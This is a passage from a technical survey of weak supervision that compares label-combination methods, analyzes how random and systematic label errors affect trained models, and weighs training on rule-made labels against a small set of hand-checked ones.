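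Copies also distort estimates of accuracy. If the triplet method compares the language model with two copies of the database, the average products are 0.32, 0.32 and 1. The third is 1 because the copies always agree. The method then estimates the language model's accuracy at 66% and the database's at 100%. The same thing happens in the extreme example from Ratner, Bach and colleagues in the previous section.

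One solution is for engineers to declare which functions depend on each other. Ratner and colleagues' 2016 paper describes four common relationships. Two functions may be similar, as when one checks a word and the other checks its dictionary form. One may fix another's mistakes, as when a search for "not cause" corrects a search for "cause". One may also reinforce some of another's labels, or two may exclude each other. The label model adds a term for each declared relationship and estimates the relationship's strength from the votes. The triplet method instead builds its groups of three from independent sources, then averages the estimates from different groups.

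Engineers may not know about every dependency between sources, particularly when the sources are language models trained on similar data. Balasubramanian and colleagues use an Ising model to learn dependencies from the votes. The model has one number for each source's tendency to vote yes and another for each pair's tendency to vote yes together. If a pair's tendency to vote yes together is the same whatever the true answer is, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with corrected weights. If that tendency depends on the true answer, the fact that both voted yes is additional evidence beyond their individual votes.

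The test used six language models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was correct. The table shows how often the combined label was right.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
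| Ising model, same dependencies for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different dependencies for each answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Weights alone added one to three points, and modeling dependence added another seven or eight. This is good evidence that shared mistakes matter when the sources are language models. But there were only six judges, or 15 pairs. The 209 labeling functions that Zhang, Cai and colleagues used for BANKING77 make 21,736 pairs, many of which would rarely vote on the same question.

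Balasubramanian and colleagues also construct a case where assuming independence gives a 97% probability of yes, although the true probability is 4%. This is less alarming because two of the three judges are worse than chance. In a second, more worrying case, every judge is better than chance, but on some questions whose correct answer is yes, nearly all of them answer no. A method that assumes independence treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence for no, and adding more judges does not help.

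Even independent errors may not be enough to tell which source will train the best model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) points out that a model doesn't copy its source's labels exactly, because it picks up some patterns and smooths over others. The paper's theorem for comparing sources requires each source's errors to be unrelated to what models learn from the other sources, and two sources can fail this condition even when their errors are unrelated to each other.

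### Confidence intervals for label probabilities

A label model may report a probability of 72% without showing how much that number depends on the model's assumptions. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reports a range instead. The method starts with an estimate of how often each labeling function errs and a margin for each estimate. It then finds the lowest and highest share of a label, in any chosen group of examples, that would fit those estimates within their margins.

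In the running example, suppose engineers know the three accuracies exactly and see how often each combination of votes occurs, but do not assume independence. They can then conclude only that the language model is right on between 60% and 80% of the questions where the database and the keyword rule both disagree with it. Assuming independence narrows this range to 72%.

In an example from Álvarez and colleagues, an engineer might keep only labels with a predicted probability above 90%, but an interval of 50–70% for that group would show that the threshold is much too optimistic. By their theorem, if the margins contain the true error rates with 95% probability, there is at least a 95% probability that the intervals for all groups are correct at the same time. This guarantee depends on the margins, so a team that underestimates its functions' errors will get intervals that are wrong or too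 narrow.

### How the methods compare

*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared combinations of label models and the models trained on their labels across 14 classification datasets. No method was consistently best. The best combination used the triplet method on four datasets, data programming on three and majority vote on one. On average, the best label models were majority vote and MeTaL, a later method from the Snorkel project that estimates the labeling functions' accuracy from how their votes vary together.

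In *Learning Hyper Label Model for Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) scored the combined labels themselves on the same 14 datasets. The table gives the average scores and three individual results. AG News and SemEval are scored by accuracy and CDR, a task about drugs and diseases, by F1, so the averages mix the two measures.

| Label model | Average | AG News | CDR | SemEval |
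|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.0 | 81.4 | 63.3 | 84.2 |
| Dawid-Skene | 44.5 | 26.6 | 0.1 | 73.5 |
| Data programming | 60.6 | 81.7 | 33.9 | 73.5 |
| Triplet method | 59.6 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 23.8 |
| MeTaL | 65.5 | 82.2 | 67.9 | 84.2 |
| Hyper label model | 69.0 | 81.4 | 71.0 | 84.2 |

Wu and colleagues' own method performed best. It is a neural network trained on randomly generated examples to combine votes. It assumes only that most labeling functions are better than chance for each class, and it doesn't estimate any new parameters for a new dataset.

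Dawid-Skene's 26.6% on AG News is about what random guessing would achieve with four topics. But in *WRENCH*, a model trained on Dawid-Skene labels reached 88.2%, the paper's best result on AG News. The two papers used the method differently, so how it is fitted seems to matter a lot.

Dawid-Skene also did well in BoxWRENCH, the 2025 benchmark from *Stronger Than You Think*. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the combined labels, then trained it further on hand-checked ones. The table shows Dawid-Skene's scores with the smallest and largest numbers of hand-checked labels they tried. The scores are macro-F1 for Claude9 (legal clauses) and accuracy for ChemProt and MASSIVE18 (requests to voice assistants).

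| Label model | Claude9, 12 labels | Claude9, 200 labels | ChemProt, 100 labels | ChemProt, 1,607 labels | MASSIVE18, 127 labels | MASSIVE18, 2,033 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 15.3 | 58.2 | 62.5 | 82.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 |
| Dawid-Skene | 15.3 | 57.2 | 61.0 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 89.3 |
| Snorkel | 13.2 | 55.7 | 61.7 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 89.9 |
| Triplet method | 10.9 | 35.2 | 60.6 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 89.4 |

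Zhang and colleagues conclude that majority vote and Dawid-Skene did best, but majority vote's lead is small, and Snorkel ties with it on MASSIVE18. The only large gap is on Claude9, where FlyingSquid's triplet method did poorly. More than 90% of that dataset belongs to one class, and FlyingSquid has to split a multi-class task into a series of yes-or-no questions, which may explain the poor result.

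### Why majority vote is hard to beat

Weighting sources by their accuracy doesn't always beat majority vote, because the weights often leave the label unchanged. If three sources are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the weighted vote gives the same label as majority vote on every example. In *Classifying Unstructured Clinical Notes via Automatic Weak Supervision*, Gao, Goswami and colleagues (2022) found that data programming only matched majority vote when it combined many automatically generated keyword rules of similar quality. When only one source votes on an example, weighting usually can't change the label.

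The weights are also estimates, and bad estimates can be worse than none. If a label model wrongly estimates that a source is perfect, it will always use that source's label, as in the example with the copied database. Majority vote also counts copies as separate evidence, but it never gives any source more than one vote. It has no parameters to fit, so it can't fit the wrong ones, which seems to have happened with Dawid-Skene on AG News.

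Later training can also mask differences between label models. In BoxWRENCH, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank as the number of hand-checked labels grew, from 1.9 points to 0.7 on ChemProt and from 6.0 to 0.6 on MASSIVE18. How much the model can correct on its own depends on the kind of errors, which the next section covers.

Elaborate methods do better when sources differ a lot and their errors fit the methods' assumptions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) replaced its training labels with votes from simulated annotators. One type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher when trained on Dawid-Skene labels than on majority-vote labels. A simpler classifier gained less than one point because label errors weren't its main limitation.

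*WRENCH* also generated labeling functions with particular weaknesses for two datasets. The label models performed similarly when the functions were the most accurate ones available. When the functions were strongly correlated, or much more accurate on some parts of the data than on others, data programming, MeTaL and the triplet method did clearly better than simpler methods. Majority vote is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a team whose sources vary widely should test alternatives on hand-checked examples.

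### When annotators really disagree

Every method so far assumes that each example has one correct label and that any other vote is a mistake. This is reasonable for deciding whether a question asks for a height, but less reasonable for deciding whether a comment is toxic or for labeling a banking question that fits two overlapping intents.

Suppose ten annotators, each assumed to be right 70% of the time, judge a comment, and seven call it toxic. The label model subtracts the three no votes from the seven yes votes and multiplies the difference by 0.85 to get the log-odds, which convert to a 97% probability that the comment is toxic. With 100 annotators and the same 70–30 split, the probability would be practically 100%, even though the annotators are just as divided. The probability is the estimated chance that "toxic" is the single correct answer, not the share of people who would give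 that answer, so a product team would be badly wrong to read 97% as near-unanimous agreement.

Majority vote loses the same information, because a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split both become "toxic". Dawid-Skene can also penalize annotators for having a different standard. If three of the ten annotators consistently find certain jokes offensive and the other seven don't, the method will estimate that those three are less accurate and give their labels less weight on other comments as well.

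In their toxicity test, Balasubramanian and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human annotators said it was. They chose half of the test comments from those that between a quarter and three quarters of annotators had called toxic. Some of the best method's 21% error rate may therefore come from comments that people disagree about.

There are still good reasons to combine labels by majority vote. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) compares training on the majority label with training on each annotator's label separately. Keeping every label uses the data efficiently if the model has the right form to describe how labels vary. But if the model is wrong for even a small part of the data, training on separate labels can lead to the wrong classifier however many examples there are, while majority vote over enough annotators still leads to the best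 one. The theory assumes annotators are interchangeable, so it doesn't cover groups who consistently apply different standards.

Engineers can avoid some of this loss by storing the individual votes along with the combined label. When the votes are split, they may then rewrite an unclear category, as with the two BANKING77 intents for a new card's arrival, or train the model to predict how many people would choose each label.

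## What a model learns from wrong labels

Engineers use the combined labels to train the end model, the one they deploy. Its input is usually only the text of each question, not the votes. Whether it repeats a labeling error depends mostly on whether the error follows a pattern it can detect in the text.

### Training on probabilities

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its predictions move away from the labels. When a label is a probability, Ratner and colleagues average the loss over the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities:

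loss for x = sum over every label y of P(y) × loss(prediction for x, y)

The usual loss in classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Take the previous section's disputed question, which had a 72% probability of asking for a height. If the model predicts HEIGHT with probability q, its loss is

−0.72 ln q − 0.28 ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = 0.72. If the engineers had rounded the label to HEIGHT, the loss would be −ln q, and training would keep moving q toward 1.

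Uncertain labels also have less influence. Each training step changes the model's score for an example in proportion to the label's probability minus the model's predicted probability. If the model predicts 50%, the difference is 47 percentage points for a 97% label and 22 for a 72% label.

In 2017, Ratner and colleagues found that models trained on their label model's probabilities scored 0.5 to 5.5 points higher across six tasks than models trained on a plain average of the votes. Since a plain average also gives a probability, the experiment shows that estimating each source's accuracy helps, but not whether keeping probabilities is better than rounding them.

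Errors in the probabilities carry over into the loss. Most label models assume that a source is equally accurate on all examples, so they can give a confident wrong label to every example in a subset where a trusted source fails. *Socratic Learning* (2016) was an early attempt to fix this by making the label model account for hidden subsets of the data.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Let p be the true chance that a certain kind of question asks for a height, and suppose that every label flips with probability r. The observed chance of a HEIGHT label is

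(1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

If r, the share of yes/no labels flipped at random, is 20%, a true 90% chance of "yes" becomes an observed chance of 74%, 50% stays at 50%, and 10% becomes 26%. As long as r is below one half, the observed chance is above 50% exactly when the true chance is, so the best decision for each question doesn't change. At r = 50%, every observed chance is 50% and the labels contain no information.

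Flipping a fraction r of the labels at random shrinks the signal by a factor of 1 − 2r. At r = 20%, the gap between the 90% and 10% questions is multiplied by 0.6, from 80 points to 48. Random variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap equally reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many examples. That is 1.6 times as many at r = 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. The same factor appears in reinforcement learning when reward signals flip at random.

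*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) introduced this model of random error and gave an efficient method for learning one important class of logical formulas at any error rate below one half. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extended a result by Laird and found the same inverse-square growth in the number of examples. The proof is one line long for a simple classifier that compares a new input with the average positive and the average negative example. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) shows that flipping labels multiplies the difference between these averages by 1 − 2r and changes nothing else.

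Random errors don't change the ranking of models either, which Diochnos calls hypothesis-ordering preservation. If a share r of the labels is wrong at random, a model that is wrong on a share e of questions disagrees with a share r + (1 − 2r)e of the labels. At r = 20%, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% appear to have error rates of 23% and 26%, so the better model still looks better, but by three percentage points instead of five.

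The best decision can change if annotators mislabel some classes more often than others. Suppose they miss 30% of height questions but never label anything else HEIGHT. A question with a 60% true chance of asking for a height gets that label only 42% of the time, so another label can become more likely. A question that clearly asks for a height still gets the label 70% of the time, so HEIGHT remains the most likely label.

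With more than two classes, a model can in theory tolerate far more random error. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) puts the limit for K classes at (K − 1)/K, assuming unlimited data and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. Below this limit, the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one. For the 77 intents in BANKING77, the limit is 98.7%.

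### Measuring the cost of wrong labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers flipped labels on Yelp reviews and trained three language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
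| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

The sharp drop at 40% fits the formula, which requires 25 times as many examples at that rate. Llama-2 scored best with 30% of its labels flipped, so small differences in this table probably mean little. Adding typing errors to the reviews themselves lowered scores by less than half a point in every case.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared two kinds of labeling error. They trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labeled the 2,818 training examples. The researchers replaced some of these labels with a random wrong option, or with the wrong option that models trained on the original labels ranked highest. In the second case, for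 example, they relabeled login problems as password problems. They did not change the 1,065 test labels.

| Labels replaced | Accuracy | Accuracy of a simple word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| 20%, most plausible wrong option | 79.4% | 75.8% |

Khan and Misri estimate that the 2,818 examples with 20% random errors were as useful as about 1,098 correct ones, or 39% as many. This is close to the 36% given by (1 − 2r)², where r is the error rate, but the match is partly luck. The formula is for two classes, and random errors should do less harm when they are spread over several wrong options. Each result with wrong labels also comes from a single training run.

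Plausible errors at the same rate lowered the score by more than twice as many points and left the examples only as useful as about 455 correct ones. The correct label was still about four times as common as its substitute, so with unlimited data the best choice would usually still be the correct label. With a few thousand examples, however, it matters a lot whether the wrong labels are consistent with each other. When a second language model relabeled the test set, it chose the most plausible wrong option in 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, so real labeling errors may fall somewhere between the two kinds in the experiment.

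The formula also implies that random errors make a model less confident, since a true chance of 90% looks like 74%. With the original labels, Khan and Misri's model was overconfident by 6.6 points on average. With 40% random errors it was underconfident by 24.3 points, although a calibration step that used the same wrong labels may have caused some of this.

### Two training sets that are 95% correct

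Suppose engineers have 100,000 questions for the voice assistant, and 5,000 of them ask for an elevation. As before, elevation is a separate intent, so those 5,000 belong under OTHER. Two kinds of error could each make about 5% of the labels wrong. With scattered errors, each label has a 5% chance of being flipped. With the earlier faulty prompt, which didn't mention elevation, the language model labels every elevation question HEIGHT and labels the rest correctly.

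| | Scattered errors | Faulty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all questions | about 95% | 95% |
| Correct labels, elevation questions | about 4,750 of 5,000 | 0 of 5,000 |
| Accuracy of a model that learns the most common label for each kind of question | 100% | 95% |
| Its accuracy on elevation questions | 100% | 0% |

The effect of wrong labels depends on the error rate within each kind of question that the model can recognize. Scattered errors give a rate of 5% for every kind, far below one half, but the faulty prompt gives a rate of 100% for elevation questions. At r = 1, the formula gives an observed chance of 1 − p, when the true chance is p.

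Collecting ten times as many questions helps a model trained on scattered errors get closer to full accuracy. With the faulty prompt, the extra questions only increase the number of wrong elevation labels from 5,000 to 50,000.

Testing may not reveal the problem. If the test labels come from the same faulty prompt, the model that gets every elevation question wrong will score 100%. A model that answers everything correctly will score about 95% on a test set with scattered errors, so a team that compared these two scores would choose the worse model.

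Few real cases are this extreme. If the prompt mislabeled only 30% of elevation questions, and their wording didn't show which ones, the model would still learn that elevation questions belong under OTHER. But if the mislabeled 30% all contained the phrase "above sea level", the model could learn the wrong label for questions with that phrase.

### How a model can beat its labels

A model can label examples that no rule covers, as Shivaram and colleagues' tweet classifier did. Suppose the database function labels "how high is the eiffel tower" as HEIGHT, along with similar questions about hundreds of other towers and mountains. No rule includes the phrase "how high", but it keeps appearing with that label, so the model can learn the association and apply it to a tower missing from the database.

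Ratner and colleagues used 33 labeling functions to train a neural network to identify chemicals that cause diseases. None of the functions labeled a sentence about "weakness after magnesium administration", but the network correctly identified the causal link. Across four tasks, the network's recall was on average 43% higher than that of the combined rules. F1 rose from 33.8 to 54.1 on a task about chemical reactions but fell from 57.4 to 54.2 on one about married couples.

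A model can also override isolated mistakes, because one wrong label has little influence when many similar questions have correct labels. In *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022) took language models pretrained on large amounts of text and trained them on majority-vote labels for eight tasks. The last two rows of the table show F1 scores, and the other rows show accuracy.

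| Task | Majority-vote labels | Model trained on them | Model trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 63.8 | 85.7 | 92.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 71.0 | 83.4 | 93.2 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 70.2 | 87.7 | 96.9 |
| Question types (TREC) | 60.8 | 66.8 | 96.7 |
| News in Yorùbá | 58.1 | 64.1 | 77.2 |
| News in Hausa | 47.9 | 46.1 | 81.6 |
| Names in news (CoNLL-03) | 60.4 | 69.2 | 92.3 |
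| Names in mixed texts (OntoNotes) | 58.9 | 67.3 | 85.7 |

The model beat its labels on seven of the eight tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. Some of this gain probably comes from examples the rules skipped rather than from mistakes the model corrected. Majority vote scored 81.4% on AG News in the previous section's comparison of label models, so the 63.8% here most likely includes guesses on examples where no rule voted.

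On three of the harder tasks (TREC, Hausa and CoNLL-03), Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the models made the same mistakes as the rules. Models trained on the rules' labels gave the rules' wrong answers much more often than models trained on correct labels did. The rule-trained models rarely failed to learn what the rules got right, and their main problem was learning the rules' errors too.

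### When a model only relearns the rules

A neural network can easily rediscover a keyword rule, because the keyword is in the text and predicts the label almost perfectly. If the model learns nothing else, it repeats the rule's mistakes and gains nothing on the examples the rule skipped.

Pretraining makes this less likely. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) took language models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words, trained them on rule-made labels, and tracked their agreement with the rules and with the correct answers. The models with little pretraining learned the rules' labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to exceed the rules' accuracy at any point in training. The model with the most pretraining was better at predicting the correct answers early on, although it had not been trained on them, and then drifted toward the rules'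 labels.

Another way to prevent a model from relearning the rules is to withhold the data the rules use. Ratner and colleagues wrote functions that labeled X-rays based on radiologists' reports, then used those labels to train a network on the images alone. The network couldn't copy a keyword rule because its input contained no report text. It ranked an abnormal image above a normal one 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a network trained on hand-made labels.

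### Students trained on a weaker model's labels

Since 2023, researchers have studied the same effect under the name weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong "student" model learns from the labels of a weaker "teacher". *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which a GPT-4-level student learned from a GPT-2-level teacher's labels and closed a substantial part of the performance gap between the two models.

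In most explanations, the student has some advantage that stops it from copying everything the teacher predicts. It may be able to represent more than the teacher, its training may penalize complicated solutions more heavily, or engineers may stop training early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyzes early stopping in a simple kind of network. The student first learns the parts of the teacher's predictions that are no more complex than the true function. Training stops before the student learns much from the remaining parts, which are the teacher's mistakes.

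In theory, a student model can improve greatly on its teacher. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data grows, even when more data does not improve the teacher at all.

Equally accurate teachers can produce students with very different errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an example with two sets of teachers, each with an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student's error is lower when the teachers' largest errors depend on something the student cannot represent, because the student then cannot learn them. The proof covers linear students, but the X-ray example works in much the same way.

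Students also learn their teachers' consistent mistakes, just as they learn the mistakes caused by a faulty prompt. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, for linear regression, a student can filter out a teacher's random variation, but structural gaps in the teacher's knowledge limit how good the student can get. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that in practice students still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and links this partly to inherited systematic mistakes.

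### Why long training memorizes wrong labels

Suppose five of 100 nearly identical height questions have the wrong label OTHER. At first, the model gives the correct label a probability q of 0.5, and every label changes the model's score by the same amount, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones 95 to 5. As q rises, each correct label has less effect and each wrong one has more. At q = 0.95, the correct labels contribute 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 and the wrong ones contribute 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, so they cancel out.

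From then on, training can reduce the loss only by treating the five mislabeled questions differently from the rest. The model might learn, for instance, that a rare name in one of them means OTHER, and it may then give the wrong answer to new questions that contain that name. A large network has enough parameters to learn an exception like this for every wrong label.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained two image classifiers for 40 passes through their training data, well past the point where test accuracy peaked. One dataset had labels from crowd workers, 40% of them wrong. By the end, the classifiers reproduced 99–100% of the wrong labels. When the researchers removed the labels their method had flagged as wrong and trained again, test accuracy rose by 11.6 points on average across 22 settings, and by 47 points in the best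 case. Removing the same number of examples at random changed it by less than about two points, so memorizing the wrong labels had lowered test accuracy.

Training fewer of a model's parameters might prevent some memorization. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study in which such methods were generally more robust than full training when 20–60% of labels were wrong. But in the paper's own results, Qwen2, which was trained this way, lost far more accuracy when 40% of labels were wrong than GPT-2, all of whose parameters were trained. Because the models themselves differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training fewer parameters.

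### Noise-robust training and what it assumes

The simplest defense against wrong labels is early stopping. Engineers measure accuracy on validation data during training and keep the version of the model with the best score. For this to work, the validation labels must not contain the same errors as the training labels. Early stopping also assumes that the model learns correct patterns before wrong ones. That is reasonable for scattered errors, but a model can learn a consistent error, such as "elevation means HEIGHT", as quickly as any correct pattern.

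Loss correction accounts for the label error rate during training. If labels flip with probability r, engineers convert the model's prediction q to r + (1 − 2r)q before comparing it with the label. At r = 20%, a prediction of 95% becomes 77%, so the model no longer has to lower its prediction to match the labels. The method needs a good estimate of r and usually assumes that r depends only on the true class. Even perfect estimates for each class wouldn't correct the faulty prompt's errors. No height question is mislabeled, so when elevation questions are always labeled HEIGHT, the correction still gives them a 100% chance of being height questions.

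Other methods change the loss. If q is the model's probability for HEIGHT, mean absolute error is 1 − q for a HEIGHT label and q for an OTHER label, which add up to 1. If labels flip at random with probability r, the expected loss is therefore r + (1 − 2r) times the loss on the correct labels, so the same model minimizes both when r is below 1/2. Cross-entropy doesn't have this property, because it grows without limit as the model's probability for the given label approaches 0.

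Mean absolute error limits the effect of wrong labels, but it also slows learning. If a model gives HEIGHT a probability of 1% and the question is labeled HEIGHT, cross-entropy changes the score for HEIGHT by 0.99 and mean absolute error changes it by about 0.01. The smaller change helps if the label is wrong, but a correct label that the model gave a low probability has just as little effect. Generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between the two losses.

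Engineers can also discard examples that have a high loss early in training, or keep their text and ignore their labels. Both methods assume that wrong labels are harder to learn than correct ones. In Li and colleagues' classifiers, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones after two passes through the data, but about the same losses after 40. Wrong labels that follow a simple rule may never have a high loss.

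In self-training, a model trained on the weak labels relabels the data, and a new model learns from the first model's most confident predictions. In Zhu and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a self-training method called COSINE reached 95.5% on Yelp, compared with 87.7% for ordinary training. The gain on Hausa was smaller, from 46.1% to 49.7%, and on OntoNotes COSINE lowered F1 from 67.3 to 64.6. Self-training assumes that confident predictions are usually correct, but a model that has learned a wrong rule can also be very confident.

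Zhu and colleagues' own method did better on the hard tasks, scoring 59.1% on Hausa and 94.8% on TREC. It repeatedly adjusts the teacher so that the student improves on hand-checked validation examples. Some of its advantage therefore comes from learning from these correct labels, which the other self-training methods use only to choose between versions of a model.

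## Weak labels against a small set of hand-checked ones

Most teams that train on weak labels also have some hand-checked ones for validation and testing, and they could train on those instead. To choose, they need to estimate how many hand-checked labels would produce an equally good model. At Google in 2018, matching the model trained on weak labels took about 80,000 hand-checked labels for one task and 12,000 for another. Models pretrained on large amounts of text need far fewer labeled examples, so for many tasks a few hundred may now be enough, and one person could check that many in an afternoon.

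### The case for training on hand-checked labels

In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu and colleagues pointed out that published methods that seemed to need only weak labels had also used hand-checked validation sets, some with thousands of examples, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They trained a model directly on the validation sets of eight datasets, and it beat all the weakly supervised methods in all but one case.

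They then studied five methods more closely, all with the pretrained model RoBERTa. The simplest is ordinary training on the weak labels. BOND and COSINE are self-training methods. L2R weights each weakly labeled example and adjusts the weights to improve the model's score on the validation set. MLC uses a second model to correct the weak labels.

The researchers tried three kinds of validation: hand-checked labels, labels from the same rules that had labeled the training data, and no validation set at all, with settings picked at random. (L2R and MLC can't run without a validation set.) They measured each model's improvement over the rules' own labels:

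gain = (model's score − rules' score) / rules' score

With hand-checked validation labels, all five methods beat the rules. With validation labels made by the rules, the methods barely beat them, and using those labels to choose settings worked no better than choosing at random. This makes sense, because the model version that best matches the rules' labels also best copies their mistakes. The gains in the previous section, where models beat their weak labels on seven of eight tasks, probably also depended on hand-checked validation data.

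Weakly supervised methods need only a small validation set, since their gains usually leveled off at around 30 hand-checked examples per class. Training directly on those examples worked even better. The weakly supervised method COSINE was ahead with fewer than five examples per class, but direct training had overtaken it by ten per class on three of four text-classification tasks, and by 10 to 20 on the relation-classification tasks. For finding names in text, direct training needed 50 sentences to overtake COSINE on CoNLL-03 and 400 on OntoNotes, which is 0.3% of the number of weakly labeled sentences COSINE used.

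Teams can also train on the weak labels first and then continue on the hand-checked ones. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary training followed by this second step did about as well as the more elaborate methods or better, with much less computing. But with 50 hand-checked examples per class, the weak labels improved the final score by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

Zhang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments for *Stronger Than You Think*. The table shows percent accuracy on five of the tasks, with 5 and 50 hand-checked examples per class. The "rules only" models used the hand-checked examples only to decide when to stop training.

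| Task | Hand-checked only (5) | Rules only (5) | Both (5) | Hand-checked only (50) | Rules only (50) | Both (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| Question types (TREC) | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
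| ChemProt | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |

With 5 hand-checked examples per class, adding the rules helps a lot, by as much as 21 points on TREC. With 50, hand-checked labels alone beat rules alone on every task, and adding the rules helps only on IMDb and ChemProt. The critique is therefore convincing for teams that can check 50 examples per class on tasks like these, but not for teams that can check only a few.

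It also matters which examples people check. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the second training step worked best when the hand-checked labels contradicted the rules about half the time, and much less well when more than 70% of them agreed with the rules. A label that confirms a rule gives the model little new information and may reinforce the rule's bias. A team checking labels for training should therefore include many examples that the rules probably mislabeled, such as those where the rules conflict.

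### How many labels are rules worth?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the older datasets make weak supervision look worse than it is. Most have only a few classes, all of similar size, many require no special knowledge, and some come with carelessly written rules. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, includes BANKING77, the legal clauses in Claude9, requests to voice assistants in MASSIVE, and Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories. Amazon31's source data has since been withdrawn.

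They measure the value of rules by a crossover point, which is the number of hand-checked labels at which a model trained only on those labels catches up with weak supervision. For weak supervision, they take the better of two models, one trained on the rules' labels and one trained on those labels and then on the same hand-checked ones. A crossover at 1,000 means that the rules stop helping once a team has 1,000 hand-checked labels.

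The crossover came before 200 hand-checked labels on four of six older datasets, but after 1,000 on BANKING77 and Amazon31. On Claude9 there was no crossover even with all 200 available labels. The next table shows the lead, in points, of the model trained on both kinds of label over the model trained only on hand-checked ones. Scores are macro-F1 for Claude9 and accuracy for the rest.

| Task | All hand-checked labels | Lead with 1/16 of them | Lead with 1/4 | Lead with 1/2 | Lead with all |
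|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 1,000 | 32.9 | 18.1 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| ChemProt, revised rules | 1,607 | 12.1 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| MASSIVE18 | 2,033 | 5.8 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude9 | 200 | 4.4 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 |

The crossover point alone can be misleading. On Amazon31, the rules keep a tiny lead even with 5,805 hand-checked labels, but that lead is already below one point at about 1,450, and few teams would write and maintain rules for so small a gain. On ChemProt and MASSIVE18, the lead almost disappears when the model trains on all the hand-checked labels.

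BANKING77 is a much better case for rules. One sixteenth of its hand-checked labels is about 62 labels for 77 intents, so some intents have no examples. A model can't learn those intents from the hand-checked labels alone, but rules can supply examples of them.

Claude9 has a similar problem because more than 90% of its clauses belong to one class. A random sample of 200 would contain fewer than 20 clauses from the other eight classes combined. With all 200 labels, the two models are almost equally accurate (91.4% and 91.3%), so the large lead in macro-F1 comes from the rare classes, which are the ones that matter for a product meant to find unfair contract terms.

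The crossover doesn't count the 250 labeled development examples that people used to help write the BANKING77 rules. With the rules and 250 other hand-checked labels, the model reached 75.2%, the same as a model trained on 500 hand-checked labels and no rules. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of the rules, because a team could train on its development examples too, but it shows that the 18-point lead required extra labeled examples.

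### Better rules and translated rules

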